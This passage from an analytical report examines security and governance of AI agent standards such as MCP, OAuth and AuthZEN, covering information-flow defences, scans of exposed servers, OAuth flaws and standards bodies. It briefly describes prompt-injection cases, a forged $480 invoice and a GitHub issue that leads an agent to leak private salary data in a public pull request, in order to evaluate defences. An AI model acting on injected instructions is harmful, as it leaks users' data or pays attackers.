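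The proofs apply to models that people translated from the specifications, and Tamarin can't verify that the translation is faithful. Jiang and colleagues also stress that their 40 findings are not 40 demonstrated flaws in live payment systems. Their "agent intent preservation" property means only that the agent stays within the user's mandate, so the forged $480 invoice could satisfy it.

There is less evidence about MCP's authorization. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) includes a small Tamarin model of two ways to hijack an MCP session. The model reproduced the attacks and the missing authorization check behind them, but MCP's July revision has since removed protocol sessions. Zheng and colleagues also worked from an earlier version of MCP. Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules for delegation are sound and leave a company's existing access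 rules intact, but those proofs concern their own design.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as a program uses it. The labels might record that an amount came from an outside email or that a file is confidential. CaMeL, a research design from 2025, applies this to agents. According to Zhou and Zhang, it separates planning from the processing of data, and an interpreter tracks which values depend on which others. For the invoice agent, a simplified plan might be:

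```text
email   = read_latest_email("Northside Paper")
amount  = extract(email, "amount due")
account = supplier_record("Northside Paper").account
pay(account, amount)
```

The planning model writes these steps from the manager's request, without seeing the email. Text in the email can change the amount, but it can't add a step or replace the account number. Before the last step, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might require the account number to come from the company's records.

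This approach would have stopped the GitHub leak. A plan to list the open issues would have no step for reading private repositories, and a policy could bar anything labelled private from a public pull request. It would not stop the forged invoice, because the plan takes the amount from the email, which gives it as $480.

Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. If an email says that a credit note reduces the bill, a fixed plan has no step for finding the credit note. Letting the email change the plan would make an attack possible again. Designers therefore define exceptions. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification lets restricted data out. Somebody has to write each exception, and a careless one removes the protection.

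Restricting the format of the data is no substitute for checking whether its source has the authority to approve an action. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer contains very little information, yet a false "yes" can release the whole document.

Later designs extend the idea. Fides tracks both confidentiality and trustworthiness throughout an agent's work. LLMbda has machine-checked proofs of noninterference, a limit on how changes to protected inputs can affect what an observer sees, but the proofs apply only within its mathematical model. A version of CaMeL for several agents sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that data from one agent doesn't become an instruction to the next. SafeFlow follows risks across tasks and messages, but it relies on an AI model to assign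 some labels, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision.

A standard could carry such labels without much new machinery. The AuthZEN request described earlier has a context field, where a gateway could add the source of each argument:

```json
"context": {
  "account": "acct-4471",
  "account_source": "supplier-records",
  "cents": 48000,
  "cents_source": "external-email"
}
```

It is hard to agree on what the labels mean and to decide whose labels to trust. MCP doesn't have a common vocabulary even for scopes. The client application is the component that tracks where a value came from, and a payment server at another company can't verify what the client reports. A signature would prove who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. Labels could be useful fairly soon inside one company, where the same security team runs the client and the gateway, but another company would have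 to take them on trust.

Zhou and Zhang suggest that tools could also have effect contracts, which list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. These would cover much more than MCP's four tool hints, but they raise the same problem of trust, because the checks will miss any effect that a contract leaves out.

### Is limiting the damage enough?

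A defender of these standards can reply that no access system has ever been able to determine what its users are thinking. Card limits are useful even though banks can't tell whether a cardholder will regret a purchase. Ibrahim and Li make a related case for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the authority its task requires. They want to build that restriction into the system rather than depend on the model's behaviour. They also accept that preventing all misuse is impractical, so they want records that help people detect it.

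For payments, this reply is convincing. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 false invoices and the agent approves 0.5% of them. With a limit of $500 per payment, the company can expect to lose at most $2,500. Without a limit, one fraudulent payment might empty the account. A weekly cap of $2,000 gives a firmer guarantee, because it would hold even if the agent approved every invoice. A company can also insure against a known maximum loss, and it may recover some of the money.

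The argument is weaker for information. In the GitHub demonstration, a single pull request disclosed the salary, so a limit on the number of calls would not have prevented the disclosure. Nobody can undo a disclosure once a stranger has read it. A $500 limit also has no obvious equivalent for private facts, since a short disclosure may do more harm than a long one.

The better protection in such cases is to give no agent all three of the abilities Willison lists. A company could let one agent read outside email but not private files, and let another read the files but not send messages. Neither agent could then answer a customer's question from the company's private records, which is the sort of job many companies want an agent to do.

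## Do deployed systems follow the standards?

*State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study by the security company Astrix, first reported that 53% of MCP servers rely on static keys and only 8.5% use OAuth (Skverer, 2025). Discussions of MCP security often repeat these figures. Astrix collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and had an AI model read each one's README, the file in which developers describe their software, but did not run the servers.

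About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server. For 26.4% of the servers, the README mentioned credentials but the model could not classify them. Dumbris (2026) later gave the same figures but attributed them partly to "actual runtime behavior", which the Astrix study never observed.

The 53% figure also depends on which credential the study counted. The payment server in the invoice example handles both the token that the agent presents to it and the credential that it presents to the bank. A README usually explains how to supply the second. The server could require an OAuth token from every agent and still fall among the 53% because it uses a fixed key at the bank. The study therefore shows that many developers ask users for long-lived secrets, which is a real risk, but it doesn't show how many servers accept requests from unauthenticated agents.

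The sample also mixed local and remote servers. Under the MCP specification, local servers should not use its OAuth process, so a local server that reads a key from its environment is following the specification. Local servers are common. Kraishan (2026) collected every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server*. Of the version records, 73.1% listed a package to install and 35.9% listed a remote address.

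Suppose there are 800 local servers and 200 remote ones, and 150 of the remote servers use OAuth. The overall adoption rate is 15%, but the rate among remote servers, the only ones the rules cover, is 75%. If developers published another 800 local servers, the overall rate would fall to about 8%, even though no remote server had changed.

### Scans of running servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only remote servers. The team, mostly from Fudan University, found candidate servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines and tried to start an MCP connection with each. Of the 7,973 live servers, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone, 29% used a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

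These percentages count some services more than once. Of the 1,118 OAuth servers the team examined more closely, 387 were duplicates. The search engines may also miss servers behind content delivery networks, the shared networks that many websites put in front of their own machines.

That gap could be large. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 remote servers and found 65 of them on the network of one such company, Cloudflare. The commercial host Smithery ran 56 of the 76, and 53 of those required authentication, compared with only 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. The sample is small, and its date is doubtful because Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, but they draw on the official registry, whose earliest records Kraishan dates to September 2025.

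In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reports a much worse figure: 91.8% of 414 live servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. However, Padilla excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which is how MCP's OAuth process normally begins, so the study left out servers that were following the rules. Servers without OAuth also aren't necessarily open, because they may require a key instead. In the largest of Padilla's four scans, 106 of 464 servers let anyone call their tools. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so such counts go out of date quickly.

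Kraishan instead scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the registry. The scanner flagged 9.57% for unauthenticated exposure, which includes switching authentication off and accepting connections from any network. After checking a sample of the findings by hand, Kraishan lowered the estimate to 6.83%. A source code scan can't detect whether an operator has put a gateway that requires a login in front of the server.

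In the newest count, from December, 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, according to *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's blog post. Astrix's figure is also 53%, but that is a coincidence, since Astrix was counting static keys.

| Study | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | READMEs from 5,205 repositories, local and remote | 53% static keys, 8.5% OAuth, 26.4% unclear |
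| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% open, 29% static keys, 30.45% OAuth |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Live remote servers that accepted a first contact | 106 of 464 open in one scan; 380 of 414 without OAuth |
| Kraishan, August 2026 | Source code of 14,353 registry servers, local and remote | 6.83% exposed without authentication, after correction |
| Sohail, date uncertain | 76 reachable remote servers | 63 required authentication, 7 open, 6 failed to connect |
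| Aleinikov, December 2026 | 8,774 remote servers | 53% open |

Estimates of the share of remote servers that are open range from about 9% to 53%, depending mainly on where the researchers looked. The 40.55% estimate is the best documented. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of the servers it was based on and found only one that wasn't a real MCP server.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so an open server doesn't necessarily break its rules. A tool that reports the weather, for example, may not need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data.

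### When the login exists but doesn't work

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that do use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. They could test only servers that let them register a client automatically and log in, which excluded, among others, 316 servers with strict company access controls. Those servers may be better protected, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

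The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was that anyone could register a client with any reply address. An attacker could register his own website, send a victim a login link and receive the authorization code once the victim approved. The team demonstrated this on a server that gives coding agents access to error reports. PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the attacker starts the login and therefore knows the verifier. MCP allowed open registration, and Zhou and colleagues want it to require limits on reply addresses. Many of the 114 servers may therefore have been unsafe without violating a requirement.

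On 81 servers, the authorization server accepted logins without PKCE or with a weaker version of it. MCP has required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, but PKCE gives an honest client little protection if the server also accepts requests without it. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show where the reply would go.

Other faults appear only after login. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes servers that apply one caller's approval to every caller. If the payment server did this, the manager's approval in the morning could let another employee's agent pay invoices in the afternoon. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists servers that forward tokens without verifying them, which MCP forbids. Kraishan estimates that this fault affects only 0.54% of the registry servers whose code was available.

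### Three failures and the rules that applied

One of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues found gave access to a company's customer database. The company meant the server for internal use but did not require a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Requiring a valid token for every request would have prevented this. MCP has had that rule since March 2025, but only for servers that adopt its optional authorization process.

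The second case involved a server that agents use to edit documents in an online workspace. An attacker could take a genuine login link, replace the reply address with his own and remove the PKCE values. If a victim approved the request, the attacker received the authorization code and could take over the account. Since 2012, OAuth has required authorization servers to compare the reply address with the registered one, which would have stopped this attack. Zhou and colleagues also blame the missing PKCE check, but enforcing PKCE alone would probably not have stopped the attacker, because he could have put his own code challenge in the link.

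The third and more recent case involves Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a security bulletin that IBM published on 28 October 2026 about Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. These versions had an automatic login, on by default, that gave full administrator access to anyone who requested it. An earlier fix had made the login tokens expire sooner, but Langflow still issued them to anyone who requested them.

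Langflow issued valid credentials without first establishing who was asking for them, so checking that a token was valid would not have helped. OAuth has also required this identity check since 2012. MCP doesn't specify how a login system should do it, so a server could perform every token check in the MCP specification and still have this flaw.

### What tests and registries can tell a user

The MCP project has official conformance tests, but its ratings apply to software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, each official SDK's maintainers run the tests and publish the results. The top tier requires a 100% pass rate and the second tier 80%. The pass rate excludes disputed and skipped tests, and no tier requires extensions such as Enterprise-Managed Authorization. An SDK can lose its tier if tests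 on its latest release fail for four weeks.

Under a newer rule, the Model Context Protocol project can't finalize a change to the protocol's observable behaviour until its conformance test suite has a test for it. Developers can run the suite on their own clients and servers, though the suite is unstable and unfinished, according to the README reproduced in PkgStats' *MCP Conformance Test Framework*.

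A server built with a good SDK can still be unsafe, because the developer may switch authentication off. Some faults are also widespread. *MCPGuard* (2026) describes a test in which 32 public servers, from companies such as Google and Microsoft, all accepted badly formed web addresses during the opening handshake. This fault is minor compared with a missing login, but it shows that servers from well-known companies don't always follow the standards closely.

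The OpenID Foundation is organizing a different kind of test, with results due at a conference on 7–9 December 2026. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026), suppliers test their products with one another and report which features worked. A supplier needs only one ticked box to count as successful. To earn the box for OAuth access, an MCP server has to refuse a request without a token and publish metadata that leads a client to the right authorization server. The published tests can show that products work together, but they don't check whether a server rejects a token issued for another service, which is one of the main protections in MCP's rules.

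Registries offer even less assurance. The official registry stores a server's description, packages and addresses but not the definitions of its tools. Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 servers with several versions had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company Ox found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers. Muncaster (2026) writes in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that more than 2% of the host names in Ox's study no longer worked and that some were for sale. Anyone who bought one could impersonate the server that had used it.

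Users will learn little more from popularity or security scores. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) cites a study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but his own scanner puts 63% in its lowest risk band.

None of these programmes certifies a running server. A company can easily check whether a server refuses a call without a token. Checking whether it also rejects tokens meant for other services takes a deliberate test with the operator's permission. A login requirement also prevents outside scanners from inspecting a server's tools, as it did for 63 of the 76 servers in Sohail's study. Sohail suggests that servers publish signed records of their tool definitions in a public log, so outsiders could examine them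 without an account.

### Why compliance is weak

One explanation is that the specification makes too much optional. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) classifies 78.5% of the 275 clauses in a 2025 version of MCP as optional. Many of the clauses don't concern security, so the total alone reveals little about it, but authorization as a whole is optional. This explains the open servers fairly well, but not the workspace server, which broke a compulsory rule.

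Another explanation may be that the rules keep changing. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) argues that servers from MCP's first year probably rest on outdated assumptions. Kraishan's data offer some support. Among servers that declared an older connection method, which MCP has since deprecated, 44.2% had a serious finding, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement. But the typical project in the registry had received an update only 16 days before the census, so its developers had a chance to adopt the newer rules, and recently updated projects were no safer than neglected ones.

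Some of the causes lie outside MCP. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many MCP servers connect to services that don't support OAuth, so their developers have little choice but to ask for a key. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers used open registration because standard OAuth software already included it. OAuth implementations also had flaws before MCP existed. According to Zhou and colleagues, Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen tested 100 OAuth providers in 2022 and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed.

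The last explanation is that nothing happens to developers who ignore the rules. An SDK can lose its tier, but Ox found that marketplaces list servers without vetting them, and unsafe projects don't seem to lose popularity. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies measured how developers respond to penalties.

Defaults seem to explain more than any of these alone. Smithery puts a login in front of the servers it hosts, which probably accounts for much of its lead over other hosts, though the kind of developer who chooses Smithery may also matter. Kraishan reaches a similar view from source code, where most exposure came from a few settings that are easy to copy from server templates. Langflow's administrator access was also a default. If this is right, changing the defaults in SDKs and hosting platforms would protect more servers than adding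 another requirement to the specification, because it would also reach developers who never read the specification.

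## Who decides what the standards say?

Three organizations make most of the decisions about what standards for agents say, such as the decisions to let MCP servers leave authorization off and to require clients to check which server sent a login reply. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts MCP, the IETF publishes the OAuth standards, and the OpenID Foundation publishes AuthZEN. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, has some smaller efforts.

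| Venue | Who may propose | Who decides | Who pays | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anyone who finds a maintainer to sponsor the proposal | Core maintainers, subject to a veto by the lead maintainers | The foundation's members | Take the dispute to the core and then the lead maintainers, or publish a modified copy |
| IETF | Anyone | Chairs judge whether a group has rough consensus; a steering group approves charters and standards | People who attend meetings, sponsors and the Internet Society | Appeal to the steering group, then to the Internet Architecture Board |
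| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs its contributor agreement | Working groups, then a vote of the foundation's members | Members | Comment during the public review before the vote |
| W3C | Anyone, in a community group | W3C, after its members review a proposed standard | Members | File a formal objection |

### From Anthropic's project to a foundation's

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation when the foundation launched on 9 December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. It started with two other projects, Block's agent goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. It now also hosts agentgateway and, since August 2026, A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says the move protects A2A from the constraints of a single vendor.

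The transfer changed who owns MCP more than who writes it. The maintainers kept the rules they had adopted in 2025. A change starts as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which anyone may write but a maintainer must sponsor. The core maintainers discuss it and vote, and the lead maintainers can veto the result. When the rules took effect, the lead maintainers were the two people who had created MCP at Anthropic. Carleton, of Anthropic, and Parecki proposed client ID metadata documents this way. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so a company has no reserved seat and can't send a replacement when its employee leaves.

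Working groups prepare larger changes. One is considering whether MCP needs an extension for agents that work with other agents, and may conclude that the existing features are enough. Its August charter, on the Model Context Protocol site, requires the group to test any proposed feature with prototypes and feedback from implementers before advancing it. This requirement gives influence to people who can build prototypes, most of whom work for companies that sell agents or tools.

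### What members of the foundation pay for

The Agentic AI Foundation guarantees each of its eight Platinum members a seat on the governing board. In its list of benefits, the foundation also promises them influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new technical projects, and full voting rights on key governance decisions. All eight places are taken. The founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

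According to the dues published by the Agentic AI Foundation, membership costs:

| Tier | Dues for an organization new to the Linux Foundation | Dues for an existing Linux Foundation member |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $370,000 | $350,000 |
| Gold | $220,000 | $200,000 |
| Silver, 5,000 or more employees | $95,000 | $75,000 |
| Silver, under 100 employees | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Associate members, such as universities and public bodies, have no votes or board representation. In *Agentic AI Foundation*, a message to a W3C mailing list, Cornejo (2025) passed on another subscriber's reaction that the new organization looked like "a pay for access model".

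That description fits the board, whose chair is a director at AWS, according to *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (Salivio, 2026). But a board seat doesn't give its holder a vote on MCP's text. When MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, its maintainers said that the board would handle money, membership and new projects, while each project kept control of its technical direction. The board has also appointed a Technical Committee. According to the foundation, the committee's members were still discussing in its first months which decisions were theirs and which were the board's.

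The board could still affect what becomes a standard without editing a specification. If two groups offered competing protocols for delegation, the board could accept one into a well-known organization and not the other. It could also decide whether to fund work that no single vendor wants to pay for, such as independent tests of running servers.

Members in the cheaper tiers seem to have got less than they expected. Pineda (2026), writing for the foundation in *A Stronger Voice*, admits that many arrived with practical experience and opinions about standards, but that the route to contributing "stayed foggy". The foundation still grew from 146 members in February to 305 by October, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced at its conference in San Jose.

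### A show of hands at the IETF

The IETF has no members and does not sell seats. People take part as individuals, although their employers usually pay for their time and travel. Its steering group consists of area directors, each responsible for part of the IETF's work. A committee of volunteers, drawn at random from experienced participants, selects the directors.

According to the DNSRF, a research body for the internet's naming system, anyone may ask for a birds-of-a-feather session, and the steering group approves or refuses the request. In May 2026, engineers asked for a session on agentproto, a proposed group on agent communication protocols. The steering group approved it in June, and the session took place in Vienna on 23 July.

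The proponents wanted a common way for agents to manage a conversation that involves several parties and media. In their example, a traveller whose agent is booking a trip says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation has to reach the right agent further down the chain while the flight booking continues. They also wanted a framework showing how identity, authorization and discovery standards fit together.

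At the end, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record the results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
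| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a group with this charter, although they had rejected its scope by more than three to one. Most people probably meant that the IETF should rewrite the charter and then form a group. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, suggested instead that people may have voted against the scope because it was incomplete rather than wrong.

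The last row should worry the proponents most. Only 42 people said they would implement the protocols, and about 100 fewer people answered this question than the one on forming a group. A low number is not unusual, because many IETF participants don't write products. But Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities around MCP and A2A, which already handle sessions and context at scale, would rebuild on a new IETF layer. The chairs acknowledged in their IETF slides that the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them.

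These counts did not decide anything. Anyone in the room or online could raise a hand, so a company that sent thirty employees could have produced thirty raised hands. IETF chairs look for rough consensus, which depends on whether a group has dealt with the serious objections rather than how many people raised them. One engineer who points out an unsolved security problem can therefore outweigh fifty who like the idea. The chairs also have to confirm the result on a mailing list, where people who did not attend can reply, and the steering group decides whether to charter the working group.

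Participants who think a decision was wrong can appeal. They normally start with the group's chairs, then go to the area director, the steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board. The IETF publishes appeals to the steering group, and its July plenary slides listed those since 2016. Critics rarely get the standard they wanted by appealing, but the steering group has to answer them in public.

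After the July session, the responsible area director, Charles Eckel, promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. Ted Hardie had suggested narrowing the work to a signalling protocol that passes context between parties. Stephen Farrell wanted to drop the framework and wait until someone had shown that agents could pass authorization information safely. An MCP maintainer had already proposed a change to the charter text, which one proponent took as a sign of cooperation.

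Three months later, another IETF group's charter listed agentproto among the groups it should coordinate with, so the effort had not ended. Agentproto is unrelated to atp, which met at the IETF's November meeting. The IETF agenda shows that atp works on Authenticated Transfer, a system of data repositories, and lists no item about agents.

### How a proposal on discovery became smaller

DAWN, the group whose charter mentions agentproto, deals with how agents find each other. If the company's invoice agent has to query a bill with a supplier's agent, it needs to find out that agent's address and which protocol to use. DAWN's proponents originally wanted it to cover agents, workloads and other named entities, both within and between organizations.

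At a session two days before agentproto's, Eric Rescorla objected that the proposed group would solve the easy part, which resembles the internet's existing naming system, and had no plan for the hard parts. He and others doubted that an agent could ask the whole internet who translates French. Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery on that scale unsolvable and wanted to limit the group to a single organization. Other participants thought leaving trust out of scope made little sense because an agent that searches widely will also find malicious ones. Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, ended the session unsure whether it would lead to a group, according to minutes from the IETF (2026).

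In its meeting report, *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026), the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC expected the formal proposal in November, but the steering group began voting in August. The ballot for the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) had enough support to pass, but one area director, Roman Danyliw, had blocked it. The draft limited discovery to "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations", which seems to cover every case, and Danyliw asked what that excluded.

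By 22 October, the steering group had approved a more tightly worded charter. Discovery between organizations now covers only cooperating parties that already trust each other, such as a company and its customers. Searching the wider internet, ranking agents and matching them to a user's request are out of scope. The group's name, DAWN, used to stand for "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities" and now stands for the narrower "Discovery of Agents With Names".

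Some people wanted the charter to cover trust, but the IETF's approved text excludes identity management and methods for evaluating trust, except for protecting the discovery information itself. An agent could therefore reliably learn that a supplier's agent exists and how to reach it, but not whether to believe what that agent writes about an unpaid bill.

A2A already lets an agent publish a card describing its abilities and how to contact it. DAWN will have to decide whether to point to such cards or define something similar, and it has no power over A2A. Such overlap may be less common than it appears. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less duplication between the two bodies' AI work than she thinks people might expect. For example, one IETF group lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, while Web Bot Auth covers proving who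 runs a crawler.

W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group is the easiest to take part in, since anyone may write to its mailing list. The list had been quiet for most of the summer, but W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org Mail Archives* shows 132 messages in October, up from 11 in September. A community group can publish a specification, but it can become a W3C standard only if a working group takes it further and W3C's members review it.

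### What governments can do

The US government mostly advises and participates. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports standards developed by industry rather than imposing its own. The concept paper on agent identity described earlier, published the same month, could lead to a project demonstrating existing identity standards in practice.

NIST, which advises the US government on standards, joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate member in October. Sandia National Laboratories and the US Army had joined at the same tier by May, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. Associates have no vote, so NIST has less formal power in the foundation than any of the eight Platinum companies. It can still influence products through its guidance, especially if government departments require suppliers to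 follow it.

The European Union gives legal weight to harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonized standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. That is a much stronger incentive than anything the Agentic AI Foundation can offer, but like the Act's logging rules, it mainly concerns high-risk systems.

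Chinese influence is easiest to see at the IETF. Eight people presented the case for agentproto, and five worked for Huawei, Alibaba or China Mobile. The other three came from Cisco and Nokia. (Orie Steele, one of the chairs, compiled the minutes with an AI agent and labelled the affiliations provisional.) By contrast, all eight founding Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation are American companies. The Chinese company Ant Group joined in October at the Gold tier, one level below. If the two venues ever produce competing protocols, companies may choose between them partly by which country's firms had more say.

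### Have vendors captured the process?

The charge of capture is that companies write the rules to suit their products, while the people affected by those products have no say. Evidence about who takes part supports much of this charge. Every guaranteed seat on the foundation's board belongs to a company that builds, hosts or uses AI systems on a large scale. All eight agentproto presenters worked for telecommunications or technology companies. DAWN is more mixed. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN)* lists one chair with a Google address and another, Adrian Farrel, with an address at his own domain. Vyncke's address is at Cisco.

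Users have some representation in the foundation. Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, and Mozilla are Associate members, and the Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member in September. But Consumer Reports has no vote, and most consumer groups could not easily pay $200,000 for a higher tier. Safety researchers have less representation. None of the 18 Associates announced in October is well known mainly for research on AI safety, although NIST evaluates AI models for security risks.

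Some decisions went against vendors, so their presence on attendance lists doesn't prove that they got what they wanted. The agentproto presenters spoke for most of the session, but attendees rejected their proposed scope. One area director's question delayed DAWN until the wording changed. MCP's July revision gave vendors extra work by requiring clients to check the issuer of each login reply.

Other decisions support the charge better. Enterprise-Managed Authorization suits employers and the companies that sell them identity systems, but employees would probably have asked for a way to decline a connection. MCP's optional authorization suits developers who want to set up servers quickly, but the people whose records are in an exposed customer database are harmed.

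Defenders of vendor participation reply that a standard protects people only if someone implements it. At the July sessions, the engineer Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody ever deployed. Hardie advised DAWN to find out what companies already publish and use successfully, and to make those systems work together. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of sending messages. Connecting every pair of 24 frameworks would take 276 connectors (24 × 23 ÷ 2), whereas a common protocol would need only one per framework. The people who maintain those frameworks know which common protocol they could adopt.

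This reply is convincing about whether a rule can work, because an engineer who runs a payment server can tell a committee that mutual TLS fails behind a gateway, and a consumer group probably can't. It is much less convincing about which risks deserve a rule, because a vendor hears quickly from customers when a login is slow but may never hear from someone whose address leaked through a customer's badly configured server.

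The draft agentproto charter shows how a risk can end up with no group responsible for it. The charter excluded the "behavioral security" of AI agents, and Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol should at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent may do. Identity went to the workload-identity group, which has adopted AIMS. Naveed Ihsanullah then asked who would record an agent's lasting owner, since the credentials from those groups expire and an investigator may need a name long after that. DAWN has also excluded identity and trust, and the proposed AUDIT group still has no charter.

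This gap can be explained without assuming capture. Each group had a good reason to narrow its work, because IETF groups with broad charters often fail to finish. But vendors pay for most of the engineering time, so a question without a commercial sponsor can easily go for years without any group taking it up. Someone whose job was to represent users or investigate accidents would have a reason to keep raising it.

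The Agentic AI Foundation could easily create such a role by letting its Associate members elect one voting member of the board, though the eight Platinum companies would still outvote that person. At the IETF, the rules already let anyone object, but the obstacle is the time it takes to follow dozens of mailing lists and the cost of travelling to meetings in Shenzhen, Vienna and San Francisco. Paying a few safety researchers and consumer advocates to do that work would probably change more than another invitation to participate.

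## Do early standards lock in weak designs?

Suppose a payment company built its MCP server in spring 2025 and let clients register themselves, as the specification then recommended. The specification now advises against that method, but some customers' agents still depend on it. The company can't switch it off without blocking new copies of those agents, and while it stays on, attackers can register too.

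The argument against standardizing early generalizes from cases like this one. It has four premises:

- Early designs are weak in ways that engineers can identify.
- Adoption makes a design more expensive to change.
- Compatibility keeps old options working after better ones appear.
- Attackers use the weakest option that a system still accepts.

If all four are true, a weak design can endanger users long after its maintainers have published a better one.

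### What MCP has changed since 2025

MCP's first version, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) introduced one the following March, and the project has revised it three times since:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization | Effect on existing software |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First rules, built on OAuth 2.1; a tool server could issue tokens itself, at default addresses | There were no earlier rules to break |
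| June 2025 | Tool servers only check tokens; clients must name the server a token is for; no more default addresses | Broke software that relied on the default addresses |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents; requests for extra scopes when needed; a second way to find login details | Mostly additions, but servers could omit a header that some older clients needed |
| July 2026 | Issuer check; separate credentials for each authorization server; dynamic registration deprecated | Little, unless a login server sends the wrong issuer name |

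The March design was seriously flawed because its worked example assumed that the tool server was also the authorization server. A developer who wanted to offer one small tool could end up writing a login system. Twelve days after the release, the contributor localden (2025) proposed leaving that job to an outside identity provider. The June revision separated the two roles, so MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in (Parecki, 2025).

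The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also required clients to include the resource parameter, which names a token's intended server (*Key Changes*, 2025). The IETF had standardized both this protection and the issuer check that MCP added in 2026 before MCP existed, so engineers could have identified both weaknesses from the start. The missing issuer check matters more for agents than for most applications. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that one MCP client may deal with a dozen authorization servers, which gives an attacker more chances to make a reply appear to come from the wrong one.

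The premise about early weakness therefore holds for MCP. However, the maintainers corrected the worst mistake in 84 days.

### Has adoption made MCP too expensive to change?

By July 2026, MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, a fourfold increase within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). There are far fewer users than downloads because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, but any change to MCP now affects a lot of software.

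The maintainers still made large changes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol sessions and of the opening handshake between client and server. Zuplo points out that the July revision removed both without deprecating them first. Descope, which sells login software, counts four breaking changes in the revision and classifies all six authorization changes as non-breaking.

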